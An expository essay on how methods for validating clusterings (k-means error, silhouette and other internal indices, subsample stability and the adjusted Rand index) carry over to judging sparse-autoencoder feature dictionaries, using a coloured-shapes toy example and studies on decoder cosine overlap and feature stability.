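# Lessons from cluster validation for judging learned feature dictionaries in neural networks

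## What clusterings and feature dictionaries are, and why both are hard to check

Cluster analysis divides a set of data points into groups whose members resemble one another. The points come without labels, so there is no known correct grouping to compare the result against. Over several decades, statisticians have developed methods, called cluster validation, for telling a good grouping from a bad one.

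Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have more recently run into a similar problem. They break a network's internal activity into a large set of recurring directions, called a feature dictionary, and hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has the true list of features for a language model, and in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat this as a key obstacle to improving the methods. The two problems are closely related mathematically, because the simplest kind of feature dictionary is a clustering. How much of the statisticians' experience applies to more complex dictionaries depends on how those dictionaries differ from clusterings.

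### K-means

K-means is one of the oldest clustering methods and still one of the most popular. It first appeared in print in 1955, and Jain (2009), in *Data clustering*, lists four independent discoveries of it. The analyst picks a number of clusters, K. The method then searches for K centres, and an assignment of every point to one of them, that make the total squared distance from points to centres as small as possible:

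J = Σₖ Σ(x in cluster k) ‖x − μₖ‖²

Here μₖ is the centre of cluster k, the mean of its points. The procedure starts from some initial centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Neither step can raise J, but k-means often stops at a local minimum, where neither step can lower J further even though a better clustering exists. Different starting centres can therefore give different clusterings of the same data. Finding the clustering with the lowest possible J is NP-hard even for two clusters, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starts and keep the run with the lowest J.

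That remedy works only for a fixed K. J always falls as K grows, reaching zero when every point is its own cluster, so analysts cannot choose K by minimizing J. Jain says that no perfect mathematical criterion exists for choosing K, and that in practice people try several values and have someone who knows the subject pick the partition that makes the most sense. The squared distance also favors ball-shaped clusters, whatever shape the real ones have.

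Some people cluster data to compress it, replacing each point with the centre of its cluster, and J directly measures how well they have done. Others want to discover underlying structure or a natural classification, which they cannot measure, so they use J as a proxy. Jain writes that an ideal cluster is compact and isolated, but that a real one is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Sparse autoencoders

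A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. In a language model there is one such list for every word fragment of the text at every layer. The list is an activation vector, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE handles an activation vector a in two stages:

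f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, on the upper line, produces a list of coefficients f, one for each feature. The function σ sets most of them to zero. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, on the lower line, multiplies each coefficient by its feature's direction, then sums the results and a constant offset b_dec to give the reconstruction â. The directions are the columns of W_dec, and together they form the dictionary.

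Training adjusts both stages to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

‖a − â‖² + λS + αL_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the direct counterpart of J. The term S penalises codes that are not sparse. It is usually the sum of the absolute coefficients, and λ sets its weight. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because TopK limits the number of active features. Some designs include the auxiliary term L_aux to prevent dead features, which never activate on any input.

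Researchers describe a finished SAE with a few numbers. Its width is the number of features in the dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Its explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations a that the reconstruction â captures, or 1 − E‖a − â‖² / Var(a).

A dictionary's width can reach tens of millions of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were alive. The researcher chooses the width, much as a k-means user chooses K. *Gemma Scope*, which describes a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, warns that even learning 30 million features would not establish that a model has 30 million, since many of them probably overlap.

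### Why a dictionary is wider than the layer it describes

A layer with 768 numbers can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so principal component analysis, the standard way of finding the main directions in data, returns at most 768. SAEs usually have far more features because of the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers proposed this hypothesis to explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things.

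The trick works when features are rarely active. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently on with probability p. A positive h means that feature 1 is on, and a negative h means that feature 2 is on. A decoder built from two ReLUs reads both features correctly unless both are on, which happens with probability p² and makes h zero. The decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. A linear decoder recovers only half the variance, however rare the features are.

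A plane can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is on, its projections onto the other two directions are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are on equally, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can tell that case from the one where all are off.

The evidence from real networks is less direct than in these toy cases. A neuron can respond to two things without superposition, because two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees away from the neurons produce the same mixed responses without overlapping. Some features also may not be single directions. In some language models the days of the week lie on a circle, though researchers dispute whether the circle is one feature or several packed into the same plane. An SAE assumes single directions with sparse coefficients, and it returns a dictionary even when that assumption is false.

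### Where the two methods meet

Dictionary learning means writing data points as sparse combinations of learned directions, and it is older than its use on neural networks. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, traces it back to k-means. If each data point uses exactly one direction, with a coefficient of one, the best dictionary consists of K cluster centres and the reconstruction error is J. The next step fixes the length of the directions at one and allows the coefficient to be plus or minus one. The coefficient is then allowed to take any value, and finally each point may use up to S directions at once, which gives the full dictionary learning problem. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) recounts that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced K-SVD, a widely used dictionary algorithm,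 as a generalisation of k-means in this sense.

In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) draw the same connection for SAEs. They describe how a TopK SAE divides the space of activation vectors into regions with flat walls, one for each possible set of k active features. If k is one, an SAE of width 10 has at most 10 regions, as k-means with 10 clusters would. Each k-means region contains the points nearest to one centre. The SAE's regions follow almost the same rule, but each centre also has a weight that moves its region's walls outward or inward. The same ten features define up to 45 regions if k is two, and up to 120 if k is three.

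Even with one active feature, an SAE does not match k-means exactly. K-means reconstructs every point in a cell as the cell's centre, whereas an SAE can vary the coefficient, so its reconstructions in a cell lie along a line. Budd and colleagues compared the methods on 100 points in the plane from three clusters. The SAE consistently had a lower error than k-means, but a higher error than a method that gives each k-means cell its own centre and best-fitting line. The drawback of that third method is that its coefficients mean something different in every cell, whereas an SAE uses one shared dictionary.

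An informal experiment posted on a web forum suggests that an SAE with one active feature per point does find clusters on easy data. The author made four sets of artificial points in the plane: five round blobs, a grid of 18 blobs, ten randomly placed ovals, and some "lollipops" (blobs with thin stems). An SAE working on the raw coordinates can do little more than pick out one linear direction, so the author first described each point by its closeness to 100 fixed anchor points. The SAE had as many features as there were true clusters, and the author assigned a point to cluster N if feature N was active on it.

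On the five blobs and the ten ovals, the typical run was nearly perfect. On the grid, the SAE mixed up several clusters until the author used more anchors, rescaled the distances and assigned points by the decoder's weights instead of the encoder's. On the lollipops, it separated heads from stems but put the boundary between them in the wrong place. The author also tried to find the number of clusters by widening the SAE until the error stopped falling. This worked for the five blobs, where the error levelled off at a width of five. On the other three datasets, the error showed no visible change at the right number of clusters, which is a common problem when picking K from a plot of J.

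The experiment did not compare the SAE with ordinary clustering algorithms, and the anchor description may have produced much of the separation before the SAE processed the data. The author also had less success with SAEs that were not limited to one active feature.

### What changes when several features are active

Without that limit, features overlap. A point in a k-means clustering belongs to only one cluster, whereas an activation vector may have fifty active features, and the inputs that activate one feature can overlap with those that activate any other. Softer variants of clustering, such as fuzzy c-means, let a point belong to several clusters to different degrees, but those degrees must sum to one. An SAE instead adds its active features together, and one feature can become more active without another becoming less active.

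Coefficients also vary in size. A feature may be strongly active on one input and barely active on the next, so the analyst must decide whether weak activation counts as membership, a decision k-means doesn't require.

Feature dictionaries have two settings, width and L0, in place of K. A wider dictionary can always match a narrower one by leaving the extra features unused, and the best code with three active features is at least as accurate as the best with two. So increasing either setting can lower the minimum achievable error and never raises it.

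Two dictionaries can be equivalent in more ways than two clusterings can. Renumbering the clusters of a partition doesn't change the partition. For dictionaries, the order of the directions doesn't matter either, and neither does their length, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficient gives the same sum. If coefficients may be negative, sign doesn't matter either. Most SAEs remove some of this freedom by fixing every direction at length one. But no convention prevents two dictionaries with quite different directions from reconstructing the same data equally well.

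### Red squares and blue rounds

For example, suppose items have a colour, red or blue, and a shape, square or round. Four perpendicular unit vectors represent these attributes: e1 for red, e2 for blue, e3 for square and e4 for round. An item's activation vector is the sum of its colour vector and shape vector, so a red square is e1 + e3, or (1, 0, 1, 0). There are four kinds of item, and two natural dictionaries for them.

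| Item | Activation vector | Features active in the combination dictionary | Features active in the attribute dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | e1 + e3 | "red square" | "red", "square" |
| Red round | e1 + e4 | "red round" | "red", "round" |
| Blue square | e2 + e3 | "blue square" | "blue", "square" |
| Blue round | e2 + e4 | "blue round" | "blue", "round" |

Both dictionaries have a width of four. The combination dictionary has an L0 of one and amounts to k-means with K = 4, where each centre coincides with one kind of item. The attribute dictionary has an L0 of two and is not a clustering, because every item falls into two of its groups.

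An ordinary ReLU SAE can implement either one with zero reconstruction error and an explained variance of 1. For the attributes, the encoder copies the activation vector and the decoder copies it back. For the combinations, the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each of the four sums in the table and subtracts one. A red square scores 2 against its own sum, 1 against "red round" and "blue square", and 0 against "blue round". After the subtraction and the ReLU, only "red square" remains, with a coefficient of 1, and the decoder returns e1 + e3. (If directions must have length one, the coefficient is √2 and the result is the same.)

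### Three kinds of validation

Statisticians classify methods of checking a clustering by the information they use. External validation compares the clustering with a known correct answer, such as an expert's labels or the groups used to generate artificial data. Internal validation uses only the data and the clustering. An internal index is a formula that computes a score from these. Perhaps the best known is the silhouette, which is higher when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the next nearest one.

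Relative validation compares several candidate clusterings of the same data and ranks them. Definitions vary in scope. *A Review of Evolutionary Multi-objective Clustering Approaches* (2021) reserves the term for comparisons between runs of one algorithm with different parameters or on different subsets of the data. Jaskowiak, Costa and Campello (2020), in *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality*, treat it as something many internal indices can be used for. Under this wider meaning, which is more convenient for dictionaries, choosing among twenty SAEs of different width and L0 is relative validation, whichever score is used to rank them.

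External validation is the most convincing of the three, but it is seldom possible because people who cluster data rarely know the right clusters in advance. They use internal indices instead. Some check is necessary because, as Jaskowiak and colleagues note, most clustering algorithms produce clusters whether or not the data contain any.

Even when the true clusters are known, they need to be used carefully in evaluation. In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) show a dataset with four true clusters on which k-means does visibly better with K = 3 than with K = 4, so an index that selects K = 4 selects the worse partition. They also acknowledge that a set of labels expresses one idea of what a cluster is, and that the same data may have several valid partitions whose merits depend on how they will be used.

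Full external validation of a feature dictionary is possible only on synthetic data, where the experimenter has chosen the ground-truth features. Explained variance and L0 are internal scores. On the coloured shapes, both dictionaries get a perfect explained variance score.

### What it means for a decomposition to be identifiable

A decomposition is identifiable if any two analysts who find the best solution for the same data and objective will get the same parts, apart from their order and, for dictionaries, their sign and length.

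Clusterings can fail this test. If an analyst runs k-means with K = 2 on one item of each kind from the example, splitting the items by colour and splitting them by shape both give J = 2, and no other split does better. The starting centres determine which of the two splits the analyst gets.

Dictionaries can go wrong in more ways than clusterings. If the objective is exact reconstruction, both dictionaries in the table meet it, and so do infinitely many others. For example, we can add any vector v to both colour directions in the attribute dictionary and subtract v from both shape directions. Every item has exactly one colour and one shape, so v cancels, and the same coefficients still reconstruct all four items exactly.

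A stricter objective can select one dictionary, but it may not be the true one. If only one feature can be active at a time, only the dictionary of combinations in the table still fits, even if the data were made by drawing colour and shape separately. Schnass gives a more formal example. The true dictionary is a set of perpendicular directions, and every data point mixes two of them with equal strength and random signs. The objective used to fit a dictionary assumes one active direction per point and rewards the size of the largest response. Since either of a point's two directions gives the same largest response, one direction of the dictionary can change without lowering the score. Tilting it towards another direction raises the largest response on points where the two occur together with the same sign, and doesn't lower it elsewhere. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum,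 and improving the fit moves the learned direction towards a blend of the two.

Schnass also proves that, with an objective that allows for the right number of active directions, the true dictionary is a local optimum if its directions do not overlap much and the active coefficients stand out clearly from the rest. Shi and colleagues add that anyone who applies such a theorem to a language model has to show either that its conditions hold there or that the theorem still holds when they are violated. They say a recognisable label on a feature is not evidence of either.

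## The view that a good decomposition shows in its geometry

An analyst with no labels and no theorem that guarantees the answer can still inspect the shape of the result. For clusterings, the usual standard is Jain's ideal of a compact and isolated cluster. Several internal indices measure how closely a clustering meets this standard, and some interpretability researchers have looked for a similar measure for feature dictionaries.

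### The silhouette

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette in 1987. Batool and Hennig (2019), in *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width*, define it for partitions, meaning clusterings that put every point in exactly one cluster. For a given point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster. Then compute its average distance to the points of each other cluster, and let b be the smallest of these averages. The point's silhouette is

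s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the whole clustering is the average of s over all points.

The value lies between −1 and 1. A point that is on average 1 unit from its own cluster and 4 units from the nearest other cluster gets (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. With the distances swapped it would get −0.75, which suggests it is in the wrong cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. An average of 0 is poor, because points are then typically no closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Random groupings tend to score even lower if there are more than two clusters, because b is the smallest of several average distances, while a is a single average.

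To choose *K*, the analyst clusters the data for each candidate *K* and keeps the clustering with the highest average silhouette. This works because the silhouette, unlike *J*, doesn't automatically improve as *K* grows. Merging two separate groups lowers it by increasing *a* for their points, and cutting a compact group in two lowers it by giving each half a very close neighbour, which decreases *b*.

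The silhouette can favour too few clusters when some groups are much closer together than others. Suppose three equally large groups lie along a line with centres at 0, 3 and 100, and two points in the same group are 0.5 apart on average. Three clusters score about 0.89. Merging the groups at 0 and 3 raises a, the mean distance to points in the same cluster, from 0.5 to 1.75 for their points. But it also raises b, the mean distance to points in the nearest other cluster, from 3 to about 100, so two clusters score about 0.99. Batool and Hennig call this a general pitfall, and point to an earlier analysis in which the silhouette gave K = 2, apparently too few. The silhouette also needs at least two clusters, so it can't be used on its own to show that the data have no clusters.

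Batool and Hennig prove that the silhouette meets three conditions that Ackerman and Ben-David proposed in 2009 for measures of clustering quality. The first is that multiplying all distances by the same number must not change the score. The second is that shrinking distances within clusters and stretching those between clusters must never lower the score, which is roughly the geometric view stated as an axiom. The third is that every clustering, except those with a single cluster or only single points, must score best for some set of distances.

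### Three other indices

The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them:

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [J / (N − K)]

N is the number of points and J is the k-means error. B is the sum over all clusters of the cluster's size times the squared distance from its centre to the mean of all the data. B + J is the same for every clustering of a dataset, so at a fixed K the index ranks clusterings exactly as J does. Dividing by K − 1 and N − K allows comparisons between different values of K, and the analyst picks the K with the highest index.

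The Davies-Bouldin index starts from the average distance between a cluster's points and its centre. For each pair of clusters, it adds the two clusters' averages and divides by the distance between their centres. It then takes each cluster's highest ratio and averages these across all clusters. A lower value is better, so the analyst picks the number of clusters, K, that minimises the index.

The Dunn index is the smallest distance between any two clusters divided by the largest diameter of any cluster. The analyst picks the number of clusters, K, that maximises it. Since the index depends on one distance and one diameter, a single stray point can change it a lot.

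In *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative*, Chicco, Campagner and colleagues (2025) report simulations in which those two indices did best on convex clusters that aren't nested. Anfossi and Chicco (2026), in *An easy guide to the Davies-Bouldin index for unsupervised internal clustering evaluation*, warn that the Davies-Bouldin index is sensitive to unequal cluster sizes, non-compact clusters and high-dimensional data. Activation vectors are high-dimensional, and the inputs that activate one feature are unlikely to form a compact group, because their other active features differ.

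### Scoring the coloured shapes

Suppose the coloured-shapes data contain many items of each of the four kinds. Items of the same kind have identical activation vectors. Items that differ in one attribute are √2 (about 1.41) apart, and items that differ in both are 2 apart.

The combination dictionary groups the items by kind. A red square is at distance 0 from the rest of its group and 1.41 from the nearest other groups, the red rounds and the blue squares. Its silhouette is (1.41 − 0)/1.41 = 1, the highest possible value, and every other item also scores 1. Choosing K by silhouette also gives K = 4 here, since splitting the items by colour alone scores 0.59, and splitting them into red items, blue squares and blue rounds scores 0.75.

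The silhouette isn't defined for the attribute dictionary, whose groups overlap, but it extends naturally if we score a red square as a member of "red" and treat "blue", "square" and "round" as its rivals. Half of the red items are squares at distance 0, and half are round at distance 1.41, so a = 0.71. The nearest rival is "square", which also contains the item. Half of its members are red squares at distance 0, and half are blue squares at distance 1.41, so b is also 0.71 and s = 0. By symmetry, every item scores 0 in both of its groups.

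If the data come from sampling colour and shape separately, the attribute dictionary is the correct one, yet its silhouette score is near 0, like that of a useless clustering. A red square is as close to "square" as it is to "red" because it is both. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) gives the standard interpretation that values near 0 mean the clusters overlap. Any dictionary with an L0 above one is supposed to have overlap, even though it is a defect in a partition.

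An obvious repair is to ignore rival groups that contain the item. The remaining rivals of a red square are "blue" and "round", both at an average distance of 1.71, so its silhouette rises to (1.71 − 0.71)/1.71 = 0.59. This is still below the combination dictionary's score of 1, because "red" includes both squares and rounds and is therefore a looser group. The penalty grows with the number of attributes. With fifty independent two-valued attributes, the correct dictionary would have a repaired silhouette of only about 0.02.

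Silhouettes for soft clusterings don't solve the problem either. Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman, in *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*, adapt the method to fuzzy clustering by using an item's degrees of membership in its main cluster and the neighbouring one. R-universe's *Getting started with Silhouette* lists several later indices based on memberships. But fuzzy memberships sum to one, so a red square would belong half to "red" and half to "square". A score based on the difference between these two memberships would again be 0.

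### Angles between features

For dictionaries, researchers can look at the angles between the directions instead of the distances between the points. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, take the absolute cosine between every two columns of the decoder and average over all pairs:

c_dec = [2 / (h(h − 1))] Σ(i<j) |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here h is the width and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The measure is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if they all lie along one line. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it to detect SAEs with the wrong L0, especially those whose L0 is too low.

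When L0 is too low, an SAE can reduce its error by blending ground-truth features that often occur together, as in Schnass's example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this on artificial data with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The only correlations were between feature 0 and each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The learned directions for features 1 to 4 all picked up a component of feature 0. This component had the same sign as the correlation and was absent when there was no correlation. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the correct features.

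This kind of mixing raises c_dec because it gives many directions a component in common. Suppose f₁, f₂ and g are perpendicular ground-truth features of length one, and the SAE mixes g into the other two:

dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is then γ₁γ₂, whereas the correct directions would have a cosine of 0. The absolute value in c_dec keeps positive and negative components from cancelling in the average.

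On the coloured shapes, c_dec ranks the two dictionaries in the opposite order from the silhouette. The attribute directions are perpendicular, so they score 0. In the combination dictionary, "red square" and "red round" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain red. Four of the six pairs share an attribute and the other two have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.33.

The measure can also distinguish the attribute dictionary from the equally accurate version that adds v to the colours and subtracts it from the shapes. If v has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to all four attribute directions, every pair of directions in the shifted version has a cosine of 0.2 or −0.2.

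| Dictionary | Explained variance | Average silhouette | c_dec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Attributes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attributes shifted by v | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

### Why low overlap is not enough

The silhouette depends on the data as well as the clustering, whereas c_dec depends only on the dictionary. Any four perpendicular directions score 0, including ones that don't correspond to any colour or shape. Because c_dec averages over all pairs, duplicates barely raise it. In a layer with 768 numbers, a dictionary containing each of 768 perpendicular directions twice would score 0.0007, while 1,536 random directions would score about 0.03.

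Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar problem with a related measure, cross-talk, which is the interference from other features when a linear formula is used to read one feature's coefficient from an activation vector. With h directions in d dimensions, the average squared interference can't fall below (h − d)/(d(h − 1)). Random directions came within 0.05% of this floor, although some researchers have taken closeness to it as a sign of an efficient arrangement. They also examined 40 released decoder matrices, 24 from SAEs and 16 from a language model's own layers. With the best linear formula for each, all 40 had more cross-talk than random directions of the same shape, from 0.55% to 20% above the floor. A dictionary made of repeated copies of one set of perpendicular directions reaches the floor exactly, although no readout could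 tell the copies apart.

In ten layers of a small language model, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model stayed within 0.65% of the floor, while those trained on the real model were further away, so SAE training alone doesn't explain the extra cross-talk. Some overlap between directions may reflect what a network has learned, and an analyst who always chose the dictionary with the least overlap would favour those trained on the random model. The case for c_dec is narrower, since it covers only comparisons between SAEs with the same width and training data but different L0.

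### Choosing L0 by the angles

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this use on a larger toy model with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were active at once. The most common was active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 exactly. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture, even though the SAE's reconstruction error was lower than the correct dictionary's at the same L0. With an L0 of 18, many features were correct and others were mixtures. Across a range of L0 values and five seeds, c_dec was lowest at 11.

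The L0 with the lowest c_dec stayed roughly the same when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, where the features had to overlap slightly. When they trained SAEs with a width of only 25, it moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common ones. Even at that L0, the learned features contained parts of the rarer features that the SAE had no room for. The minimum can therefore indicate the best L0 for a given width even when the learned features are not right.

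Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier can predict labels from only a few features. In layer 7 of the Llama model, c_dec had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of the Gemma model, it fell steeply as L0 rose from low values and then stayed almost flat over a long range. In both cases, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, at the elbow where the steep part of the curve ended. Finding an elbow requires some judgement, as it does when an analyst picks K from a plot of J.

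BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, which amounts to one threshold for all features, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. In layer 12 of the Gemma model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs had a much lower c_dec than BatchTopK SAEs and also did much better at probing.

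Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried a measure that uses the data. They projected training inputs onto the decoder directions and plotted a histogram of the projections. An input should have almost no projection onto most features, so a clean dictionary should produce a narrow peak around zero. If the directions contain components of many ground-truth features, arbitrary inputs will have larger positive and negative projections onto them, which widens the peak.

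For the BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, the peak was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a large hump also appeared at projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some features and too low for others, which can happen when all features share a threshold. That would also explain why JumpReLU worked better at a high L0. If they are right, no single L0, and no single average over the dictionary, describes the quality of every feature.

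They conclude that the right L0 for this layer is about 200 to 250, whereas most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100. Because the minimum of c_dec is often broad, they recommend using it to rule out an L0 that is clearly wrong, alongside tests such as sparse probing. They think it is most useful where no labelled tests exist, as with SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models.

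### Crowded features recur more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied single features and found what looks like the opposite pattern. They wanted to predict which features would recur with a different seed without training more SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs of width 8,192 on one layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model, with three seeds for each setting. They called a feature stable if both other dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if neither did. They excluded features that had a match in only one.

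Lim and colleagues then computed six statistics for each feature from a single run. One was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features turned out to be more stable than isolated ones. The team had expected the opposite, because every run should have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves more freedom. The same intuition underlies the preference for well-separated clusters in clustering.

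AUROC measures the strength of the prediction as the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 64 active features per input, crowding alone reached 0.816. The rise in reconstruction error from removing the feature reached 0.802, its average activation 0.780, and how often it was active only 0.610. All six statistics together reached 0.869. Without crowding, the other five still reached 0.837, so they contain much of the information in crowding. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2 small, though weaker there at 0.698.

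Crowding and stability are both calculated from cosines between directions, so the result could be an artefact. A feature in a dense region might have a match in the other dictionary only because many directions are nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the other dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the first. No feature then had a match at 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

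They also checked whether matched features are active on the same text. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the feature and its second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, and was 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. Counting only matches with a correlation of at least 0.5 in both other runs left the combined AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.872.

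Lim and colleagues consider two explanations for why features in crowded regions are matched across runs more often than isolated ones. Crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run learns features for, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. Or each run may find the same region but place different directions in it, some of which happen to be close enough to count as matches. The activation data favour the first explanation, since the match is active on the same text as the original feature and other nearby directions are not. However, all their runs used the training data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

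### Whether the two findings conflict

The two measures can vary almost independently. Neighbour crowding depends on ten neighbours, while c_dec averages over all 8,191 other features. If each feature had ten neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, these pairs would add only about 0.0006 to c_dec. Random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions already have an average of about 0.035. A dictionary can therefore have tight local groups and a low c_dec. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared dictionaries with different L0, whereas Lim and colleagues compared features within one dictionary.

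A deeper disagreement concerns what correct features would look like. The proof that mixing raises c_dec assumes perpendicular ground-truth features, and in the toy model with overlapping features, all the overlaps were small. If a language model represents related concepts by similar directions, the correct dictionary contains groups of similar directions, and spreading them apart would make it worse. That would fit the first explanation by Lim and colleagues.

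But mixing could also produce crowded features that recur. If a common ground-truth feature is mixed into many learned directions, those directions move closer together. Every run with the same L0 is under the same pressure to mix, so the same mixtures may appear each time and be active on the same text. Neither the rotation test nor the activation test would detect this, since both check only whether two runs agree. Distinguishing correct crowded features from mixed ones would require synthetic data in which some ground-truth features are close together.

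One of the comparisons by Lim and colleagues is closer to the setting of *Sparse but Wrong*. As they raised the number of active features from 64 to 256, the similarity between directions within a dictionary fell, and the share of stable features dropped from 64% to 3.4%. The dictionaries with the best geometry by this measure were therefore the least reproducible, but dead features may well explain their lower similarity. At 256, 69% of the features were dead, compared with less than 1% at 64, and dead features may have kept directions close to their random starting ones. Dead features can't explain all of the drop in stability, because only about 16% of the live features were stable.

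## The view that a good decomposition recurs when the fit is repeated

Lim and colleagues used geometry to predict which features would recur in another run, assuming that recurrence is desirable. Statisticians make the same assumption about clusterings. Clusters should reappear in a fresh sample if they come from the process that produced the data, but not if they come from an accident of one sample.

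Levine and Domany (2000), in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, give the example of a scientist who measures the weight and shade of her mice and finds two clusters with a gap between them. The points actually come from a single distribution shaped like a figure eight. The gap arose by chance, and a second batch would probably not show it. She has no second batch, so Levine and Domany propose drawing random subsets of her data and clustering each one.

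According to *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), this approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require a definition of a good cluster. The silhouette formula gives higher scores to compact groups. A stability test leaves the shape of the clusters to the clustering algorithm and measures only whether the algorithm finds them again.

### Clustering many subsamples

Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002), in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, use the following procedure:

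1. Fix a number of clusters, K.
2. Draw two random subsamples, each containing the same large fraction of the data.
3. Cluster each subsample into K clusters.
4. Find the points that are in both subsamples, and compute how similar the two clusterings are on those points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 100 similarity scores, then move to the next K.

The chosen K is the largest for which the scores are concentrated near 1. On data from four round clusters, the scores were close to 1 for K = 2, 3 and 4, then spread out widely from K = 5. Two and three clusters were also stable because the four groups were unevenly spaced, so there was one best way to merge them. On 208 points scattered evenly through a cube, the scores were spread out at every K, which correctly suggested that there were no clusters. The silhouette method gave nine clusters for the same points.

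In another version, Levine and Domany compare the clustering of each subsample with that of the full data, and count how often the two agree on whether neighbouring points belong together. They tested this on 200 points in two groups along a line, using 100 subsamples of 130 points. Agreement peaked at the settings that recovered the two groups. It was also high when all points formed one cluster or each formed its own, so they look for a peak between these trivial extremes.

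In *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, Lange and colleagues (2004) measure how well a clustering can be reproduced on a second sample. Their subsamples have no points in common, so they train a classifier on the cluster labels of the first subsample and use it to predict labels for the second. They then count how often the predictions disagree with the second subsample's own clustering. This kind of disagreement grows with the number of clusters requested, K, even if the data have no clusters, as von Luxburg shows, so Lange and colleagues divide it by the disagreement they get after shuffling the labels.

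### The adjusted Rand index

All these methods need a score for the agreement between two partitions. Comparing the labels directly doesn't work, since cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in another. The Rand index avoids the problem by looking at pairs of points. It is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, either because both put the two points together or because both keep them apart. But unrelated partitions also agree on many pairs by chance. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie introduced in 1985, corrects for this:

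ARI = (S − E) / [(A + B)/2 − E], where E = AB/P

Here P is the total number of pairs of items, A and B are the numbers of pairs that the first and second partitions place in the same cluster, and S is the number that both do. E is the expected value of S if items were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

A set of 100 coloured shapes contains 25 of each of four kinds. K-means with K = 2 may split them by colour in one run and by shape in the next. Each split puts 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs together, and the two splits have 1,200 of these pairs in common. The Rand index is 0.49, which looks like partial agreement. But the number of common pairs expected by chance, E, is about 1,213, so the adjusted index is −0.01. With K = 4, any two runs that find the four kinds agree perfectly. A stability test therefore selects K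 = 4, as the silhouette did.
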